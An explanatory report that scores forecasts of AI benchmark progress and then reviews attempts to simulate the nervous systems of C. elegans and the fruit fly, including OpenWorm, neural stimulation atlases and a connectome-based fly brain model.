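On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. Some of the starting scores include results from o3, an OpenAI model, but some forecasters saw lower scores from before its release.

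The forecasters predicted progress on RE-Bench and mathematics well. They underestimated progress in computer use and especially in cybersecurity, where the best score rose 47 percentage points instead of the 27 they predicted. Epoch AI thinks some failed to extrapolate the existing trend, while others assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores for hacking.

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the scores down, because other analyses found that only 5 to 10% of the questions were faulty. In its own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, close to the forecast, but no single model had solved that many. Epoch AI suggested that models still fall short on some problems, or that the forecast missed by chance.

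The forecasters' largest error was underestimating revenue, partly because their starting figure was outdated. The three companies' revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024, not $4.7 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting far more Americans to consider technology the country's main problem than did.

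They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for the models' ability to act on their own. Together, these imply one or two increases, and all three happened. A 30% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened, and three related events are too few to show a bias, but these results are also in the direction of underestimating progress.

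We can't judge from one year of forecasts whether the same people are right about AGI. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI if only one of them thinks the tests measure progress towards it. For example, the forecasting researcher Eli Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it will take several decades.

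## How far have attempts to simulate the worm C. elegans come?

Forecasts of AGI are hard to score, partly because people disagree about what would count as AGI. Progress in simulating C. elegans should be easier to judge, because the worm is tiny, biologists have studied it for decades, and two of the people who tried to simulate it quantified their progress.

### The animal and its map

An adult *C. elegans* is about 1 mm long and 0.05 mm wide, and it lives for roughly two weeks at 20 °C. Most are hermaphrodites, which have 302 neurons by the standard count. Some recent authors, including Zanichelli and colleagues, write 300. They are probably leaving out a pair of cells named CAN, which lie along the worm's excretory canal. These cells look like neurons, but they have no clear synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and don't use many of the genes that the worm's other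 neurons share, so some biologists no longer count them.

The worm does a surprising amount with so few cells. It crawls forward, reverses and turns. When it loses its food, it searches nearby with sharp turns and then ranges further. It can find its way towards salt and the temperature it prefers. It learns to approach smells it has met with food and to avoid those it has met with harm. It also has sleep-like states, for example while moulting.

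John White and colleagues in Cambridge published the map of the C. elegans nervous system in 1986. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next; 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells; and about 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, where neurons act on muscles. The work took 15 years according to Zanichelli and colleagues, or 13 according to a history of the field by OpenWorm, the best-known worm simulation project. White's group tried to use a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, but it wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens through stacks of printed photographs.

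White and his colleagues combined images from three adult hermaphrodites, one larva and one adult male, so their wiring map doesn't exactly match any single worm. Later teams corrected errors in it and mapped about ten more nervous systems or large parts of them, so people who simulate the worm today have better maps.

### Models from 1991 to 2012

In 1991 the physicists Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös modelled the forces on a crawling worm from its internal fluid pressure, elastic skin, muscles and friction with the ground. They assumed that the worm times its muscles using sensors in its body that detect stretching. The simulated worm moved forward, so the idea was at least workable, but the model did not simulate the worm's 302 neurons.

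In the late 1990s, two groups planned much bigger simulations. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, was meant to include the worm's body, all its senses, and every neuron and synapse. The group published four papers on parts of the model but never finished it. The Perfect *C. elegans* Project in Tokyo released only an initial report.

A group at Hiroshima University got further in 2004 with a virtual worm that backed away from a poke on the head. White's map showed which neurons were connected but not how strongly, so the researchers used machine learning to find connection strengths that produced the right response. This showed that the wiring could produce a retreat, but not that real worms use those strengths. According to a 2025 history in the magazine Asterisk, the virtual worm didn't do much else.

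Researchers who picked a narrower target did better. The worm swims in liquid, crawls on dense gel and moves in intermediate ways on anything in between. In *Gait modulation in C. elegans* (2012), Boyle, Berri and Cohen reproduced this range with a single mechanism, in which feedback from the worm's senses controls the muscles that bend its body. They modelled only forward movement.

### OpenWorm and Nemaload

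OpenWorm began on 1 January 2010, when the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted that his New Year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student in San Diego, liked the idea, and by early 2011 they had a team. The project relies heavily on volunteers and publishes all its code.

*OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a project to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. One program, c302, calculates the activity of the neurons, which raises the calcium level in simulated muscle cells and makes them contract. A second program, Sibernetic, models the body as particles and calculates how it bends and pushes against its surroundings. The team had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let current in and out of a cell, so it estimated the others from related channels in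 other animals. Signals also ran only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm couldn't sense anything.

David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought that a wiring map of dead worms was of little use by itself. He compared it to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left. His project, Nemaload, was going to use optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. An automated system would disturb individual neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the others reacted. After each round, a statistical model would select the most useful disturbance to try next.

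Dalrymple didn't get that far. Asterisk reports that he abandoned Nemaload in 2012, while OpenWorm's history has it ending in October 2013.

### A forecast with 99.8% confidence

In 2011 the programmer Jeff Kaufman wrote on LessWrong that he had looked for successful worm simulations and found none. Dalrymple replied that he expected to finish in two to three years and would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. When another reader asked for probabilities, he gave 76% for "a complete functional simulation" of the worm's nervous system by 8 June 2014 and 99.8% for one by 1 January 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a LessWrong post from 2021, reprints the exchange.

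Dalrymple didn't define "complete functional simulation", but nothing that existed on either date came close. The first miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, since a good forecaster who says 76% should be wrong about a quarter of the time. The second is much stronger evidence, because Dalrymple had left only a 0.2% chance, or one in 500, that the problem would still be open in 2020.

One common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Dalrymple scored 0.58 on the first forecast and 0.996 on the second. A guess of 50% would have scored 0.25 on each.

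In the same comment, Dalrymple called himself a disciple of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and said he was prone to "ridiculously near-future dates", but he still left himself almost no room for error.

Dalrymple later said that with $1 million in seed money he wouldn't have had to cancel the project when he did. A speaker at a 2020 workshop, whom the LessWrong post identifies as Dalrymple, described a failed attempt to simulate the worm. One participant recalled that he blamed technical constraints and said the necessary technology could be built but nobody was interested in it. These are good explanations of why Nemaload failed, but they don't excuse the forecast. Dalrymple's prediction that a simulation would exist wasn't conditional on funding, so his 99.8% confidence should have allowed for a project running out of money.

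Larson was more careful, telling CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way towards where we need to get". He didn't give a date, but at the pace of its first four years, the project would finish between 2024 and 2031. The percentage was hard to trust because nobody knew how much work remained. By 2021 Larson was arguing that the field needed its own version of the Allen Institute, a large neuroscience institute in Seattle, to bring together specialists from many disciplines.

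### Models fitted to living worms

Newer models make more use of recordings from living worms. The most detailed is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024 after presenting an earlier version as *MetaWorm*. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, and 14 types of ion channel. The researchers checked their models of five representative neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and estimated the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then used an optimisation program to find connection strengths that made the network's activity resemble recordings of the worm's brain.

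BAAIWorm also has a body with 96 muscles, and what happens to the body affects the neurons in turn. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. When the researchers removed its synapses or gap junctions, it had trouble moving forward.

To see how realistic the activity was, they calculated the correlation between each pair of neurons, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely the two rose and fell together. Zanichelli and colleagues reported an average squared difference of 0.076 between the model's correlations and the real ones. The square root of that is about 0.28, so if two real neurons have a correlation of 0.5, the model might typically put it near 0.2 or 0.8. That is a fairly rough match, and the error figure mostly measures how well the optimisation worked, since the researchers had chosen the connection strengths to match such recordings.

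Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024), by contrast, trained artificial neural networks to predict a worm's neural activity from its earlier activity, without modeling the biology. They used recordings from 284 worms. The networks learned from the first half of each recording and predicted the second half. The predictions stayed accurate for roughly 14 to 21 seconds (20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each).

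The error shrank steadily with more data, and from this trend Simeon and colleagues estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead, a little over two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then the network would have no body and no information about what the worm was sensing. In the terms Zanichelli and colleagues use, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### What works in late 2026

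OpenWorm's current model does less than its reputation suggests. According to a February roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026), the model has 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a body of about 100,000 particles, which together produce movement in runs of 15 milliseconds. Its neurons are all identical, whereas real worms have well over a hundred types. The team reports that the model's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of those of real worms. But a crawling worm takes a second or two to complete one wave, so a 15-millisecond run is too short to confirm the frequency. The team's software for checking movement automatically is also broken.

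The roadmap divides the path to a complete adult worm, with all 959 of its non-reproductive cells, into seven phases, of which only the first works. OpenWorm set a target of September 2026 for giving the neurons 128 distinct types and December 2026 for a worm that responds to touch and finds its way by chemicals and temperature, but it has set no date for the complete worm. The roadmap still needs the approval of OpenWorm's founder, and the project doesn't commit to dates for whole phases, so these targets are much weaker statements than Dalrymple's.

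Other groups have already simulated some of these behaviours. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) connected a network of 279 neurons to a simulated body and produced typical movements by injecting virtual current into some of the neurons. Of the worm's 302 neurons, the network leaves out the 20 in the throat and three without known synapses. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* introduces modWorm, a later model from the University of Washington that moves forwards or backwards in response to signals in its neurons or a push on its body.

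Hironaka and Sumi, in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, modelled something closer to learning. A worm prefers more or less salt depending on the salt level it experienced earlier. In their 2025 model, this preference reverses when the connection from a salt-sensing neuron to the next neuron changes from inhibiting to exciting it. Hironaka and Sumi made that change themselves, so the model shows what a memory might consist of but not how a worm forms one. They also used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far, to choose values for electrical properties that nobody had measured.

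The table lists the closest models for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Closest models |
|---|---|
| Crawling forward | OpenWorm, BAAIWorm, modWorm and others |
| Changing smoothly from swimming to crawling | Boyle and colleagues |
| Reversing after a touch or push | The Hiroshima model and modWorm |
| Moving towards a chemical | BAAIWorm, Hironaka and Sumi |
| Changing its salt preference | Hironaka and Sumi, if someone reverses the connection |
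| Finding a preferred temperature | Planned for OpenWorm |
| Learning about smells, or sleeping | None of these |

No model covers more than a few of these rows, and researchers can't simply join the models, because each fills in the unknown numbers differently. Realistic movement is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a worm connectome that "controls" a virtual fly that walks convincingly.

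Papers from 2026 haven't closed the gap. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts a worm's changing shape from recordings of its neurons, including one recording left out of the training data. Each experiment captured only some of the neurons, so the researchers treated the neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour was known. The model therefore predicts movement but doesn't show how one neuron affects another. In October, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) described a small worm simulation on an Intel chip designed to imitate nerve cells. The paper still lists the lack of complete biological data among the main barriers to simulating nervous systems.

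Some neuroscientists remain optimistic. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that a working copy of some small animal's brain may be only several years away. This forecast gives no date, probability or named animal, so it will be harder to check than Dalrymple's.

### How hard has anyone tried?

C. elegans is a popular laboratory animal, but most research on it has nothing to do with simulation, so its popularity doesn't mean that a large scientific effort to simulate it has failed. Zanichelli and colleagues note that grants tend to pay for narrow questions, such as what happens when a researcher disables a single neuron, and that no laboratory has all the skills needed to build a complete model.

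OpenWorm has had very little money. Its 2014 Kickstarter campaign raised $121,000. In May 2026, Larson announced that John White, who mapped the worm's wiring, had given the project his share of a scientific prize (*John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, 2026). The gift, the largest in OpenWorm's history, will pay for updates to an online worm viewer and for students' travel to conferences. White wrote that the project's original goal may well be attainable with the data now available.

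In its roadmap, OpenWorm estimates that the five tasks in the next phase will take 133 hours in total. Most of the other phases can't start until this one is finished. If the estimate is right, one person working full time could do it in under four weeks. None of the five tasks has a named person in charge.

OpenWorm's fifteen years of work were mostly part-time, which makes the worm weaker evidence that simulating a nervous system is hard. That doesn't make the problem easy, though. More money in 2011 might have sped up the development of the recording methods that researchers use today, but it could not have bought them then, because many didn't exist yet or weren't ready for practical use.

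Simeon and colleagues would need recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms to accurately predict about two minutes of neural activity, and only for the neurons the microscope can see. One of the larger existing datasets has about 16 minutes of recording per worm. At that rate, recording 8,400 worms would take about 2,240 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work on a single microscope. That is a lot of work for one laboratory but a small project for a national research programme.

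## Why is the worm's wiring diagram not enough to simulate it?

A modeller can get part of the equation for a single neuron from the worm's connectome, but most of the numbers in it have to be measured in living worms.

### The equation for one neuron

A neuron's voltage V is the electrical difference between its inside and its outside. In a common simple model, it changes according to

C × dV/dt = −g₀(V − E₀) − Σ gⱼsⱼ(V − Eⱼ) − Σ hₖ(V − Vₖ)

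On the left, dV/dt is how fast the voltage changes, and C (the capacitance) is how much charge it takes to change the voltage by a given amount. The right side adds up the currents, and Σ means the sum over all connections of one kind.

The leak, −g₀(V − E₀), is current through ion channels that stay open. It pulls the voltage towards a resting value E₀, more strongly when g₀ is larger. Each chemical synapse pulls the voltage towards its own value Eⱼ, which excites the neuron if Eⱼ is above the resting value and inhibits it if Eⱼ is below. The strength of the synapse is gⱼ, and sⱼ runs from 0 to 1 depending on how active the sending neuron has been. The last term is for gap junctions, which pull the voltage towards the neighbouring neuron's voltage Vₖ with strength hₖ.

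Take a neuron with a leak strength of 1, a resting voltage of −40 millivolts (mV) and one fully active synapse. Its voltage settles where the two pulls balance, at

V = (g₀E₀ + g₁E₁) / (g₀ + g₁)

| Synapse | Strength g₁ | Pulls towards E₁ | Voltage settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, excitatory | 1 | 0 mV | −20 mV |
| Weak, excitatory | 0.1 | 0 mV | −36 mV |
| Strong, inhibitory | 1 | −60 mV | −50 mV |

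The connectome would show each of the three synapses as a line from one neuron to another. The next table lists what the connectome contributes to each part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | What the connectome shows |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Nearly everything, though some synapses differ between worms |
| Strength of each connection (gⱼ, hₖ) | The number and size of the contacts, a rough guide |
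| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits (Eⱼ) | Nothing directly |
| Timing of each synapse (sⱼ) | Nothing |
| Capacitance (C) | An estimate from the cell's surface area |
| Leak (g₀, E₀) | Nothing |

Modellers often use the genes active in two neurons to guess whether a synapse between them excites or inhibits, but this can give the wrong answer. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD and its partner AIY have the molecular machinery for an inhibitory connection, but stimulating AFD excites AIY.

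The equation is also too simple. Real neurons have ion channels that open and close as the voltage changes, and each type of channel adds another term to the equation. Learning alters the strengths of synapses and, as Asterisk points out, the properties of the neurons themselves, so even a perfect set of numbers would describe the worm only at one moment. The neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder wrote in 2013 that it wasn't possible to "simply go from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons". *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) quotes this in support of a plan to collect the missing data.

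### Counting the unknowns

A rough count, using White's totals for the connections and the 14 types of ion channel in BAAIWorm, looks like this:

| Unknown | How many |
|---|---|
| Strength and sign of about 5,000 chemical synapses | 10,000 |
| Strength of about 600 gap junctions | 600 |
| Capacitance, leak strength and resting voltage of 302 neurons | 906 |
| Amount of each of 14 types of ion channel in 302 neurons | 4,228 |
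| Total | About 15,700 |

A modeller can reduce this number by assuming that similar cells are identical. Taylor, Santpere and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system*, measured gene activity in all 118 classes of the worm's neurons. If every neuron in a class had the same membrane and channels, the total would fall to about 12,600. But the count leaves out the timing of synapses, changes with learning and signals that don't travel through synapses.

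One of the largest sets of recordings comes from Adam Atanas and colleagues, who filmed about 60 freely moving worms for roughly 1,000 minutes in total. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Atanas's team tracked about 150 neurons in the head and took 1.7 three-dimensional images per second. The recordings therefore contain about 100,000 images and 15 million readings, or nearly 1,000 readings for every unknown.

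Many of the calcium readings from the worm's neurons repeat one another, because calcium signals change slowly and the activity of many neurons rises and falls together. This shared activity is the more serious problem, because filming for longer doesn't solve it.

### Why more recordings may not help

Suppose a neuron's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the activities of two input neurons. A researcher wants to know the weights and has two candidates, (3, −1) and (1, 1). In the first, the second input inhibits the neuron, and in the second it excites it. But the two inputs always fire together:

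| Situation | Output with weights (3, −1) | Output with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both inputs at 5 | 10 | 10 |
| First input at 1, second silenced | 3 | 1 |

When the inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the output depends only on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂. Any two weights that add up to 2, such as (2, 0) or (100, −98), therefore produce the same output. Even a ten-year recording could not distinguish these pairs, but briefly silencing one input would.

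Real neurons' activity rarely matches perfectly, which makes the two candidates a little easier to tell apart. If the first input is at 1 and the second at 0.9, the candidates predict 2.1 and 1.9. This difference is a tenth of the one the researcher gets by silencing an input. When readings are averaged, random measurement error shrinks with the square root of their number, so detecting the smaller difference as clearly takes a hundred times as many readings.

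The worm has many inputs like this. Most of its neuron types come as a left and a right cell with similar wiring, similar gene activity and correlated signals. A model fitted to recordings can easily get the two cells' combined effect right while getting their individual effects wrong. It would then predict ordinary activity well, but its predictions would fail when someone disables one of the cells.

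The same thing happens in much smaller circuits. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. More than 400,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, though some had very different connection strengths from one another.

A connectome narrows the range of possible models because it rules out connections that don't exist. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested how much this helps by training an artificial "student" network to copy a "teacher". Both had the same connection strengths, but the properties of their individual neurons differed. The shared wiring often did little to constrain the student's activity, though recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could fix this. That is encouraging, but the student started with the correct strength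 of every connection, and nobody has those strengths for the worm.

Haspel and colleagues used a simple simulated network of 100 neurons to compare the effects of recording for longer and of deliberately disturbing the network. Longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat, disturbances improved them dramatically, and combining the two worked best. Their simulation was linear, meaning that effects add up, so it is a poor guide to how much data a real worm would require.

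The Asterisk article is more hopeful about recordings. It suggests filming thousands of worms and using symbolic regression, a method that searches for formulas that fit the data, to work out the capacitance of every neuron and the strength of every connection. The two-weight problem applies here too, because without disturbances in the data, the search could find a formula that fits the data accurately but has the wrong connection strengths.

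### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A Princeton team has done the experiment needed in the two-weight example on most of the neuron pairs in the worm's head. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons one by one with light, filmed the others, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. Their 2022 preprint, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, reports six fewer pairs and describes the method in detail.

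The team engineered worms whose neurons all contained a light-sensitive protein, a calcium indicator and coloured markers for telling the cells apart. The light used for filming must not activate the neurons, so the usual combinations of proteins work poorly. *TWISP*, a paper about this strain of worm, calls that a major challenge. The team held each worm still and, every 30 seconds, aimed a light pulse of up to half a second at a single neuron. They did this in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each.

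About 1,300 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a connection. Most pairs passed neither that test nor the strict test for being unconnected, so the results leave open whether they are connected.

To compare the results with the connectome, Randi and colleagues built a model much like the equation above. They took the connection strengths from synapse counts, the signs from gene activity and the remaining numbers from earlier worm models. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron and recorded how the others responded.

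Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than other pairs. But its R² for the size of the responses, which would be 1 if the predictions were perfect, was below zero, meaning that the predictions were worse than giving every pair the average response.

They then let a computer choose the most favourable strengths and signs for the connections on the map, without adding new ones. The match improved but was still poor. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that better measurements of the known synapses wouldn't be enough. The model also relied on assumed membrane properties, and errors in those could spoil the predictions even if the map were complete.

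Measured signals also predicted the worm's undisturbed activity better than anatomy did. The researchers used their measurements to simulate which neurons' activity should rise and fall together, and the results matched recordings from other worms more closely than the connectome model's did.

The experiment has limits that matter for simulation. The worms couldn't crawl, and stimulating one neuron at a time can't show what happens when two inputs combine. The measurements also don't directly give the strength of each synapse, because the responses include signals that passed through other neurons. When one neuron responded to another, the two were on average about two steps apart on the wiring map.

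### Signals that bypass the wiring

Part of the mismatch comes from neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift from the neuron that releases them to cells it has no synapse with. An electron microscope image doesn't show which cells the neuropeptides reach.

Randi and colleagues tested the role of neuropeptides with 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed to release the packets that hold these and some other signalling molecules. The mutants' signals matched the connectome somewhat better than those of normal worms, as expected if the mutants had lost some signals that travel outside the mapped wiring. In 53 pairs of neurons, normal worms had a clear functional connection and the mutants clearly had none.

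One example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The connectome model predicted almost no response in the neurons URX, ADL and AWB when RID was active, but all three responded strongly in normal worms. They responded less strongly or less often in mutants. The three neurons also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

The 53 pairs are only about 4% of the connections the team found, but the true share is probably higher. A pair that communicates through both synapses and neuropeptides keeps some of its signal in the mutant, so the test would miss it. Still, many connections survived the mutation, and synapses clearly carry much of the signaling.

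Biologists have begun to work out which neurons could be signalling to which others through neuropeptides. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them. In 2023 Isabel Beets and colleagues published 461 matching pairs of neuropeptide and receptor. Some neuropeptides and some receptors belong to several pairs. Researchers can combine these pairs with Taylor's data on gene activity to look up which neurons probably make a given neuropeptide and which could detect it.

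These lists show only which signals are possible. A neuron may have the right receptor and still get too little of the neuropeptide to respond. The effects also last from seconds to hours, so adding another synapse to the equation wouldn't capture them. The missing term would have to include how much of each substance is present, how it spreads and how long it lasts.

This form of signalling may especially suit a very small animal, since the molecules don't have far to travel. Mammals use neuropeptides too, but Randi and colleagues note that a larger brain may limit their speed and reach.

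### What microscopes and electrodes can reach

The most accurate way to measure a neuron's electrical properties is patch clamping, in which a researcher seals a fine glass pipette onto the cell. In the worm, this requires cutting through the tough outer layer and keeping the animal still, so the recordings can't capture normal behaviour. With effort, a researcher can record about three neurons at once. Three neurons form three pairs, so testing all 45,451 possible pairs would take more than 15,000 worms, even if every attempt worked.

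Calcium imaging records many more cells, but only about half of the worm's neurons. About two thirds of the cell bodies are in the head, and the rest are along the body and in the tail. A microscope sharp enough to separate the crowded cells in the head usually can't fit the whole worm in view. A crawling worm also bends and squashes its nervous system, so software has to track each cell as it moves. Strong light harms the animal, and typical sessions last only 5 to 15 minutes.

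Imaging speed is another problem. Haspel and colleagues want at least 10 images per second and preferably 100, but Atanas's recordings have 1.7. Slow imaging misses less in the worm than it would in a mouse, because most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes. But a few do spike, and nobody knows how often that happens in normal life.

Indicators that glow in response to voltage would measure neural activity more directly than calcium indicators do, but their signals are weaker. In 2024 Tokunaga and colleagues used them to image several hundred worms at 20 to 250 images per second, but they recorded only individual neurons, and only for 30 to 60 seconds per worm.

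### The plan to measure every neuron's effects

Haspel and colleagues want to extend the stimulation experiments to the whole nervous system. For each neuron, they would work out a rule that gives its output from its inputs and current state. They would then combine the rules into a simulation and attach it to a simulated body.

In one version of the plan, narrow channels of fluid would carry paralysed worms under a microscope ten at a time. The worms would be engineered so that each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of producing a light-sensitive protein, which gives an average worm two neurons that respond to light. The researchers could stimulate only those neurons by illuminating the whole worm, which is much cheaper than aiming a laser at a single cell. About 13% of the worms would have no light-sensitive neurons and would serve as a comparison group. After recording from thousands of worms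 with different combinations of light-sensitive neurons, the team would train a neural network to predict each neuron's response.

They estimate that one automated microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. They calculate a much smaller minimum of about 900 worms, recorded for 1,000 seconds each. Their paper gives the total as 250 days of recording, but 900,000 seconds is 250 hours, or less than 11 days.

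Its authors call this estimate very uncertain, and it looks optimistic. Randi's team had already recorded for up to 75 hours, nearly a third as long, and couldn't classify most of its pairs. But even if the plan needed ten times as many worms, a microscope running at the estimated rate would finish in a little over two months.

Building the system would probably take much longer than running it. The worms, automated handling, microscope and cell-identification software would all have to work together, and earlier experiments relied heavily on manual work. The main text of the plan contains no budget, so the plan is hard to compare with other uses of the money.

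The plan also doesn't aim to simulate everything a worm does. Its list of basic behaviours includes crawling, feeding, defecation and egg laying, but not learning, because the experiments last minutes and learning can take much longer. In a simulation that met all of these goals, the strengths of the connections would still be fixed.

Modellers have begun to test their simulations against the existing stimulation data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The researchers stimulated the simulated cells one at a time and compared the responses with Randi's measurements. Without stimulation, the simulated network settled into a state that favoured forward movement, a bias other researchers had also found in the worm's network.

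### How much biology does a simulation need?

Researchers who agree that the connectome isn't enough still disagree about what to add. Haspel and colleagues would leave out most of the chemistry inside each neuron. They think that if a neuron reliably turns certain inputs into certain outputs, a simulation can use that rule without representing the ion channels behind it. Researchers would then not have to measure most of the 15,700 unknowns, such as capacitance and the number of channels.

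The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* describes both this approach and a more detailed one, in which researchers would map the molecules in each neuron, predict or measure how they behave, and calculate the neuron's electrical properties from them. The essay proposes recording a worm's activity, then mapping the same worm's wiring and molecules. These data currently come from different worms, so a modeller can't tell whether two neurons behave differently because of their molecules or because the animals differed.

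The simpler approach is risky because different parts of a single worm neuron can carry separate signals, so one output per neuron may be too few. Genetically identical worms also differ in some of their synapses, so averaging many animals could produce a set of numbers that fits none of them. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the importance of gap junctions, particular proteins and the non-neuronal cells known as glia is also unsettled.

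The detailed approach has the opposite weakness, because each molecule added to the model brings new numbers to measure, many of which may not affect what the worm does. Researchers can tell whether a detail matters only by building models with and without it and testing both on worms that weren't used to build either one.

How much detail a simulation needs also depends on what people want to predict. The Transmitter suggests removing a type of ion channel from a simulated worm and comparing the result with a real worm whose genes have been edited to remove the same channel. A model made only of input-output rules can predict what happens when someone stimulates a neuron, but it can't be tested this way because it doesn't include ion channels.

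## Have the brains of flies, mice or humans been simulated?

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet modellers have made some surprisingly good predictions about it. In 2024 a team built a simulation of the adult fly's brain almost entirely from its wiring map, and most of the predictions they tested in living flies were correct. In March 2026 a company connected that simulation to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly, though its own technical description shows that it had not. Simulations of mouse and human brains contain far more neurons, but the modellers had to guess nearly all of the wiring.

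### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome, or wiring map, of an adult female fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation based on an earlier version of the map, with 127,400 neurons.

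Each neuron in it follows a rule known as leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron adds up its inputs, drifts back to its resting voltage when nothing arrives, and sends a spike when its voltage crosses a threshold. The voltage v changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

where V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 mV, T is 20 milliseconds (ms) and g is the recent input. Whenever a connected neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two, or drops by that amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. The jump then fades, losing almost two thirds of its size every 5 ms. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms.

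Suppose one neuron has 100 synapses onto another that is at rest. A single spike makes g jump by 27.5 mV, but g fades so fast that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, and the neuron needs 7 mV to fire:

| Spikes from the first neuron | Highest voltage in the second | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| One | −47.7 mV | No |
| Two, 50 ms apart | −47.2 mV | No |
| Two, 10 ms apart | Reaches −45 mV | Yes |

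By a rough count, a model of the worm's brain has about 15,700 unknown parameters, and one of the fly's would have millions. Shiu and colleagues avoided almost all of them by giving every neuron the same resting voltage, threshold and timing, which they took from earlier research on flies. They used software that predicts a neuron's chemical transmitter from microscope images to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit.

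They fitted only the 0.275 mV, choosing it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron named MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with.

The model leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger, learning and the shapes of the neurons. Its neurons also fire only when stimulated, which caused at least one wrong prediction. In real flies, activating a neuron type named Phantom makes the fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits a second neuron that normally inhibits a third. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

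### What the accuracy figures count

To test the model, the team used flies in which light switches on a single type of neuron. For 106 types, they asked the model whether activating the type would make MN9 fire, and then checked whether real flies lifted their proboscis:

| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that they wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

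The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes the announcement of the uploaded fly, which said the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That figure probably comes from this experiment, in which the "motor behavior" was one movement of one body part.

Most types of neuron don't move the proboscis, so it is easy to score well. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do move it, with only one false alarm.

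The paper's 91% accuracy figure covers all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, including these 106. The accuracy on the other 58 is 84%.

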